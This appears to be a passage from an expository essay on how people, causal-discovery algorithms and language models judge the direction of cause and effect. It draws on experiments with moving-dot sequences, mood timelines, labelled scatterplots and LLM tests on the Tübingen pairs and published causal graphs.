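In a second experiment, Meding and colleagues fixed the noise at r = 0.5, where its distribution is clearly two-humped, and shortened the sequences in steps from 100 positions to 2. Four observers judged 40 sequences of each length. The table shows how many positions each judge needed to reach 75 percent accuracy, and what information it had beforehand.

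| | Available beforehand | Positions needed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | The exact equation and noise distribution | 7.7 | −0.7 to 11.2 |
| Neural network | 30,000 labelled series | 8.1 | −1.9 to 12.5 |
| People | Labelled practice, and feedback after every answer | 17.8 | 14.4 to 22.4 |
| Five-line rule | The kind of noise | 18.1 | 14.2 to 46.5 |
| Residual-dependence algorithm | No labels and no knowledge of the noise | 42.7 | 28.9 to 58.9 |

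(The negative limits come from the fitted curves and only mean that the estimates are imprecise.)

People needed eighteen positions, which take about four and a half seconds to watch. That is less than half as much data as an established causal algorithm needed, but people were given more information in advance. The number of positions needed rises roughly as advance information shrinks, so much of the difference may come from that extra information.

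The algorithm is also handicapped by its standard routine for fitting autoregressive models, which works poorly on short series. It was effectively guessing on sequences of eight positions or fewer, though Meding and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation might do better. The ideal observer was not quite optimal either, because its calculation leaves out some terms for the ends of the sequence, as a referee pointed out in the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS 2019). These terms hardly matter for 100 positions but do for ten. Another referee noted that the network received each sequence all at once, while people saw one position at a time.

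### Comparing the answers trial by trial

Meding and colleagues tested all the observers and programs in the second experiment on the same sequences, which let them check how often any two gave the same answer. Accuracy alone does not show this, because two equally accurate observers or programs can make different mistakes.

If two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make their mistakes independently, they should agree on a share

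p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the trials. The first term covers trials where both are right and the second covers trials where both are wrong. With accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 62 percent, or about 25 of 40 trials. Agreement on 33 would suggest that the two use similar information.

Observers agreed with one another more often than this formula predicts. They agreed with the residual-dependence algorithm, the network and the ideal observer about as often as independent judges would. The network and the ideal observer had nearly identical accuracies, but their mistakes were largely independent of each other. Meding and colleagues added random errors to the perceived positions or the final decisions of the network and the ideal observer. This brought the accuracy of both closer to that of people, but made their answers on individual trials only slightly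 more like people's.

The five-line rule agreed with people much more often. The paper concludes that people probably use something similar to the rule, although this isn't entirely consistent with a sentence that describes people as independent of all four programs.

That conclusion is plausible, and the reports of swapped colours support it, but the test is not fully independent. Meding and colleagues wrote the rule after the observers had described their experience, so it may fit these observers partly because it was based on their descriptions. Observers could also agree closely with the rule while using a different procedure. Someone who watches for any sudden large jump, without finding the furthest point, would succeed and fail on many of the same sequences as the rule. A stronger test would use new observers and sequences on which two such rules give opposite answers.

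### Selected observers and uniform noise

The figure of 18 positions comes from four people whom Meding and colleagues picked because they were good at the task. According to the paper, all four were among the best of the ten in the first experiment, but according to the earlier draft, two of them came from a pilot study. Either way, people in general would do worse, since seven of the original seventeen failed the screening even with long sequences and easy noise. The selection is less of a problem than in the scatterplot study because the second experiment used new sequences, so lucky guesses in the first could not raise scores in the second.

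Three of the four people needed about 14, 14 and 19 positions, and the fourth, who admitted to not paying full attention, needed about 31. The group's interval of 14.4 to 22.4 accounts for chance variation between trials but not for variation between people.

Meding and colleagues found that observers did not improve within blocks. In the first experiment, average accuracy was 82 percent in the first 20 trials and 80 percent in the rest. Meding and colleagues take the observers' sensitivity to such subtle differences as a hint that the ability is perceptual, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where one of them works, describes it as perceptual rather than deliberate. But steady accuracy within a block does not rule out learning before it. Observers saw the coloured examples first, and under the rule they had to find out which kind of jump goes with which colour. The experiment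 shows that people can use this asymmetry after brief training, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recognise the direction of time, or of a cause, without being told what to look for.

The results for uniform noise are the hardest to explain. People scored 50 percent, which is chance, and only one of the ten scored above 65 percent. Uniform noise and two-humped noise leave similar patterns in the residuals. Meding and colleagues calculated that uniform noise should be about as difficult as two-humped noise with r = 0.73, where people scored around 65 percent. The five-line rule scored 75 percent, so people should have done better than chance if they were using it.

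One possible reason is that uniform noise has no easy version to practise on, so ten examples at full difficulty may not have been enough to learn which way the cue points. That would not explain why observers who had already practised on two-humped noise failed to transfer what they had learned, and Meding and colleagues say they cannot resolve the puzzle. The five-line rule is therefore at best an incomplete account of what people do.

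The task is also far from the problem of two variables. The observers judged the order of events in one quantity, and the result does not imply that they could look at a plot of altitude and temperature and say which is the cause. For causal discovery, this difference matters more than one referee's objection that the task had "low ecological validity", meaning that it resembles little that people encounter outside a laboratory. Meding and colleagues reply that artificial stimuli can still reveal how vision works, and they suggest that sensitivity to unusual motion could help an animal notice a predator behind moving grass.

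The same data could provide a closer test if each position were plotted against the one before it, giving an ordinary scatterplot of a cause and its effect. With the coin-toss noise of the simplified version, the points lie on two parallel lines, and every value of the cause has a point on both. After the axes are swapped, each value on the horizontal axis has a point on only one line. If people who can classify the moving dots could also tell these two plots apart, that would begin to answer León-Villagrá and Lucas's question.

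### Later tests of people and of AI models

Later experiments with people address a similar problem but involve more than two variables. In *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* (2025), participants took part in three sessions with objects and then reported which variables they thought were related. None would say which variable was the cause, and all said they would need more data. Three causal discovery algorithms recovered the correct graph fairly reliably.

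The participants also brought expectations. After the first two sessions, 24 percent drew a link between the colour of a glass and its weight, although there was none. After the third, fewer than 5 percent did. More data therefore corrected a false belief about whether two variables were related, but still nobody named a direction. Declining to answer may have been sensible, but it means that the accuracy of people and algorithms cannot be compared.

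*How We identify cause-effect relationships given evidence* (2023), an exploratory study, asked people to work out how three variables were related. They did only 10 to 20 percent better than random guessing. Their accuracy depended more on whether they had only observed a variable or had data from interventions on it than on the number of connections, and it did not fall steadily as that number grew.

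Language models have had similar tests, mostly on systems now several generations old. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received 100 rows of numbers for three variables and had to identify which were correlated, and which remained dependent when another was held fixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best, but with precise numbers all the models had an F1 score near 0.5, which the paper equates with random guessing. Giving more digits did not help. The paper argues that splitting numbers into tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, distorts their values. If that is right, the models misread the data before they reached any question of cause and effect, and they might have done better with a plot of the points.

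*CausalVLBench* (2025) tests models that accept images, but its images, such as before-and-after pictures of an intervention, show systems whose variables the prompt describes. A model can therefore use the variables' meanings and the intervention's effect, which an unlabelled scatterplot doesn't provide. No published study seems to have shown current multimodal models unlabelled plots of cause-effect pairs and compared their answers with people's.

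## What people use to judge direction outside such tests

People who judged unlabelled scatterplots and moving dots had only the values to go on, but in ordinary life they usually have more information. Soo and Rottman (2014), in *Learning Causal Direction from Transitions with Continuous and Noisy Variables*, name four cues that laypeople use to infer direction: intervening, the order of events, the belief that a cause, when present, produces its effect, and the way two variables change over time. People also know what many variables represent, and they can use that knowledge without any measurements.

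### Intervening and the order of events

A person can test whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch. If the lamp behaves differently when the switch is up than when it is down, the switch affects the lamp. This test applies the definition of causation, and it needs a record of which values someone set from outside. A sample of paired values doesn't include that record. If the switch position and the lamp's state always match, the data look the same whether people were setting the switch or the lamp.

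People can use the order of events to judge direction only if they know when each event happened. Rottman and Keil (2011), in *Learning Causal Direction from Repeated Observations over Time*, give the example of two women with colds. If Linda falls ill on Monday and Sarah on Wednesday, Linda probably infected Sarah. A data row that records only that both were ill that week doesn't show who fell ill first. Rottman and Keil add that the delay may be too short to notice, or that the observer may see only occasional snapshots. Order can also mislead. A barometer falls before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both.

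### The belief that a present cause brings its effect

People sometimes assume that whenever a cause is present, its effect will be present too. Soo and Rottman trace this cue to Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2011) and point to related work by Deverett and Kemp (2012) on deterministic causal networks. Suppose someone notes on 100 mornings whether a sprinkler is on and whether the lawn is wet:

| | Lawn wet | Lawn dry |
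|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 30 | 0 |
| Sprinkler off | 20 | 50 |

If wet grass always turned the sprinkler on, the sprinkler would have been on during all 50 wet mornings, but it was off on 20 of them. A sprinkler that always wets the grass fits the table, because rain can account for those 20 mornings. So the sprinkler must be the cause.

This reasoning works on a sample of pairs without times or interventions, but the sample gives no grounds for believing that causes never fail. Suppose a virus is the only cause of a rash but produces it in just half of the people it infects. Of 100 people, 15 have both, 15 have only the virus, 70 have neither, and nobody has only the rash. The rash never appears without the virus, just as the sprinkler never ran without a wet lawn, so anyone who holds this belief will wrongly conclude that the rash causes the virus.

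The assumption that an effect never occurs without its cause is correct for the virus, but for the lawn it would make wet grass the cause of the sprinkler running. Neither table shows whether the assumption holds, so this cue, like additive noise, gives a direction only to someone who already assumes something about the mechanism.

### Learning from which variable moves alone

When a cause changes, its effect usually changes with it, but an effect can also change for some other reason while its cause stays as it was. If Y sometimes moves alone and X never does, X is probably the cause. Soo and Rottman illustrate this with the moods of two friends over four days:

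| Day | X's mood | Y's mood | What changed | If X influences Y | If Y influences X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | – | – | – |
| 2 | Bad | Bad | Both | Something upset X, and it spread to Y | Something upset Y, and it spread to X |
| 3 | Bad | Good | Y alone | Something cheered Y up | Something cheered Y up, but it failed to spread to X |
| 4 | Bad | Good | Nothing | Nothing happened | Nothing happened |

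Only day 3 favours one direction. In Rottman and Keil's model of this reasoning, a change in the cause carries over to the effect with probability s. If X influences Y, day 3 requires only an outside event that affects Y. If Y influences X, the change in Y must also fail to carry over to X, which has probability 1 − s. Day 3 is therefore 1/(1 − s) times as probable if X is the cause as it is if Y is the cause, or five times as probable when s = 0.8.

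When only one person's mood changes, the change is evidence of direction only if the two moods matched beforehand. If Y's mood turned bad again on day 5, X's mood would already be bad, so there would be nothing to carry over. That change is equally probable whether X influences Y or Y influences X.

The cue works only if the rows are in their original order and the variables tend to stay the same from one day to the next. Rottman and Keil show how much the order matters with an example of two friends, Bill and Tim, over eight days. Both are in a good mood on three days and both are in a bad mood on three. On one day only Bill's mood is good, and on another only Tim's is. Without the order, swapping the two columns leaves the data unchanged, so no method for independent pairs could choose a direction. In one order, both mismatches arise because Tim's mood changes. With s = 0.8, that favours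 Bill as the influence by 25 to 1. If the two unmatched days are swapped, both mismatches arise because Bill's mood changes, and the odds become 25 to 1 for Tim.

In one experiment, 36 people at Yale saw two friends' moods over 16 days, one day at a time. They chose a one-way influence more often when only one friend's mood changed without the other's changing than when the same days came in an order that favoured neither direction. With the neutral order, most of those who had chosen a one-way influence in the other condition said that each friend influenced the other. In a second experiment with three friends, people chose between a chain of influence and one friend who influenced the other two. These two structures are Markov equivalent, so nobody could tell them apart without the order of the days. With the order, 71 percent of the 28 participants chose correctly in one condition and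 75 percent in the other, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Soo and Rottman then made the task harder by using finer scales and noise. Participants saw graphs of two spouses' moods on a scale from 1 to 9 over 25 days. Between one day and the next, nothing happened 12 times, both moods moved 6 times and Y moved alone 6 times. X never moved alone. After each graph, people answered on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant unsure. Soo and Rottman recoded the answers so that higher numbers meant more confidence that X influenced Y.

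| Graphs | Average answer | Same days in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.83 | 4.72 |
| Noise only when both moods moved | 5.74 | 4.79 |
| Noise throughout, large shocks | 5.34 | – |
| Noise throughout, shocks of any size | 5.05 | – |

Shocks here are outside events that change a mood. Large shocks changed it by at least two points, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. When shocks were small enough to be mistaken for noise, people favoured neither direction. The figure of 5.34 is only weak evidence that people could judge direction when shocks were large, because it is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test and does not differ significantly from 5.05.

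Even without noise, the average answer was only about a fifth of the way from "unsure" to full confidence, although the cue pointed in the same direction every time. People are sensitive to lone changes, but on average they do not rely on them heavily.

The shuffled graphs were a control. Y varied more than X in these data, and Soo and Rottman wanted to rule out that people were simply calling the more variable spouse the effect. When the order was shuffled, the average fell slightly below 5, so if the greater spread of Y had any influence, it made people more likely to choose the wrong answer.

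### Knowing what the variables are

People rarely see a plot without labels, and they often have an opinion before they see any data. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much an increase in one named quantity would cause an increase in another. The study used 56 pairs and no charts. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 people chose 1. For alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders, 85 chose 4 or 5. For "variable A" and "variable B", the answers spread across the scale.

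Another 229 people answered the same questions with a chart of invented data beside each one. A stronger association in the chart raised their ratings, and so did a stronger belief about that pair in the first group. The published regression makes it possible to compare the two influences for scatterplots. A pair that people tended to believe in, with an average belief of 3.66, would get a rating of roughly 3.3 even if the plot showed no association at all. A pair with an average belief of 2.01 would get roughly 3.1 with the strongest association. A shapeless cloud with plausible labels therefore looked at least as causal as a tight line with implausible ones. (Individual answers varied a lot, and the regression accounts for only 17 percent of the variation.)

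The type of chart also matters. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues showed 136 people the same data, with a correlation of 0.6, under four different sets of labels. People agreed most with causal statements when they saw the data as bar graphs or text, and less when they saw it as a scatterplot.

These experiments measure how strongly people believe in a link whose direction is given in the question, not whether they would choose the right direction themselves. A follow-up by Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, comes a little closer. They showed scatterplots to 60 people online and 10 in person and asked what they noticed. For plots with strong patterns, 12 of 30 responses used explicitly causal words when the labels named a pair whose link people strongly believe in, such as engine horsepower and car price.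 None did when the labels named a pair whose link few people believe in, such as savings amount and credit risk level, although the points were the same. When a pattern contradicted their beliefs, people in the interviews often suggested a confounder or a biased sample, both of which most two-variable methods have to assume are absent.

Wang and colleagues swapped the axes of three plots for one pair of variables, putting blood pressure on the horizontal axis, where readers expect the cause, and alcohol consumption on the vertical. Every participant still treated alcohol as the cause. This was a small side test with invented data, but it suggests that people judged direction from the words rather than the layout of the plot.

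There seems to be no published score for how accurately people judge the Tübingen pairs from the names alone. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) ran the closest experiment, described in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the names from 85 Tübingen pairs. About 50 workers judged each pair, choosing whether A causes B, B causes A, something else causes both, or the two are unrelated. For 80 percent of the pairs, the majority saw a causal link in one direction or the other.

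When Berenberg and Bagrow shuffled the names so that most pairs no longer belonged together, the majority still saw a causal link in 40 percent of the shuffled pairs. Some of these pairs may be related, because the names come from a fairly narrow range of subjects, but people probably also see causal links where there are none. The answers could have been scored for direction, but the published result merges the two directions.

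Knowledge also differs from person to person. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people descriptions of the variables in a small medical network called Asia and asked how each pair was related. Some participants gave extreme answers to almost every question, while others varied their answers more. Participants also agreed much more on some pairs than on others. Any single figure for how accurately people judge direction from variable names would therefore depend on who was asked and which pairs they were asked about.

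### Language models given only the names

Language models provide the closest thing to a large-scale test of such knowledge. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave models only the names of the Tübingen variables and asked which variable in each pair caused the other. They report 89 percent accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 96 percent for GPT-4. Most methods that use the measurements score between 60 and 77 percent.

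These models are now several generations old, and their answers may have come from their training text. The Tübingen pairs and their labels have been public for years, and *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a model could have memorised them. A model may also have read elsewhere that air gets colder with height. *Causal Parrots* (2023) conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was already in its training text. On this view, the model learns which causal statements people write down, as it learns other regularities in text, and never infers a cause from observations.

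Some evidence fits this conjecture. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) examined two models whose training text can be inspected. The models were more likely to answer correctly about causal relations that occurred more often in that text. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests that removed either the data or the names from the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed without the data but fell sharply without the names.

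Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested memory more directly, using well-known causal graphs instead of the Tübingen pairs. They gave GPT-4 only the name of a graph and asked it to list the variables, which it did perfectly for three of six graphs. Causal understanding alone could not produce the 37 variables of the medical network Alarm from its name, so this is good evidence of memorisation. The model may not have memorised the arrows, though. Given all of Alarm's variables, it reached an F1 score of only 0.49 for the arrows. It got every arrow right in three small graphs, including Asia, but general knowledge, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, might be enough for that.

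Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training ended. They compared a model that saw only the names with methods that used only data, and with a combination in which the model's graph guided the PC algorithm. Where the original data were unavailable, they simulated them from the graph. The table gives F1 scores for relations that follow curves:

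| Graph | Best of the data-only methods | Names only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Complications of COVID-19 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The scores from names are far below those on the older graphs. On Asia, the same way of questioning a model had given 0.93. Memorisation is one explanation, but the new graphs are also harder. The five experts who drew up the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially. A low F1 score can also come from missing arrows rather than getting their directions wrong. On the lung graph, 90 percent of the arrows the model proposed were correct, but it missed more than half of the real ones. Choosing between two directions for a pair already known to be causal, as in the Tübingen test, is a much easier task.

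Other evidence suggests that models can do more than recall a published graph. *DMCD* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables. One test case is a simulated chemical plant whose published graph uses neutral names such as X₁ and X₂, so remembering that graph would not help with variables described in words. The method reached F1 scores of 0.79 on ecological measurements and up to 0.88 on data from computer systems, but it also uses the measurements, so these scores do not show how well it would do from names alone. *ACCESS* (2025) tested four small models on pairs of everyday events without context and calls their accuracy "fairly humble".

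Variable names could in principle help identify confounders, which are rarely detectable from two columns of numbers. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested whether language models could pick out the confounders that experts had listed for a study of heart drugs. The models were only slightly more likely to pick the experts' confounders than other variables, even though their training data included text about the right answers. Their answers also changed with the order of the multiple-choice options.

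A reader may not notice such mistakes if the answers look plausible. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024), participants rated causal graphs that GPT-4 had drawn from variable labels alone slightly above graphs drawn by domain experts, and far above graphs produced by algorithms that used only data. But people judge such graphs using the same general knowledge that GPT-4 learned from text, so their ratings partly measure how well a graph matches common opinion.

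Common opinion becomes a problem when the evidence contradicts it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models causal questions whose stated evidence supported an answer against common sense. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time, while a simple classifier that read their internal activity recovered the supported answer about 97 percent of the time. The models had evidently processed the evidence, but they often answered according to common sense, as the people who read the alcohol plots followed their own beliefs.

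### Whether names count as less information

Someone who judges the direction from the names "altitude" and "temperature" uses 19 letters, while a method that works from the German weather station data uses 698 numbers. The person therefore needs far less information, not counting what they already know.

But the variables' names help only a reader who already knows something about the variables. People have felt the cold on a mountain and learned some physics at school, and language models have trained on a great deal of text by such people. Part of that knowledge comes from experiments, so it includes the results of interventions, which observational data lack. Relying on what others found by intervening is a sensible way to judge direction, but it does not use less evidence.

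The statistical methods also rely on background, since their designers chose the assumptions and FoundCause trained on millions of simulated data sets. But nothing in FoundCause's simulations concerns altitude in particular, whereas a person or language model can use the variables' names to recall facts about that pair. If the variables were called A and B, the statistical method would give the same answer, while the person and the language model would have no basis for one.

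Answering from the variables' names also has an advantage on the Tübingen pairs that is unrelated to memorisation. Mooij and colleagues chose and labelled the pairs by thinking about what the variables mean, so anyone who answers from the names repeats the procedure that produced the answer key. GPT-4's score of 96 percent therefore shows mainly that it agreed with the collectors about cases they chose for being clear. The score is little evidence of how well it would judge relations that nobody has yet worked out, where a method of inferring direction would be most useful.

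For someone with a practical question, this may not matter. Asking an expert or a model takes less work than collecting 349 measurements, and when the causal direction is well known, their answer is probably better than that of any two-variable method. When the direction is less well known, the two sources can complement each other. On the Alzheimer's graph, names alone scored 0.56 and the best data-only method scored 0.55, while the better of two combinations reached 0.73. The size of that gain suggests that the names supplied information that was not in the data.
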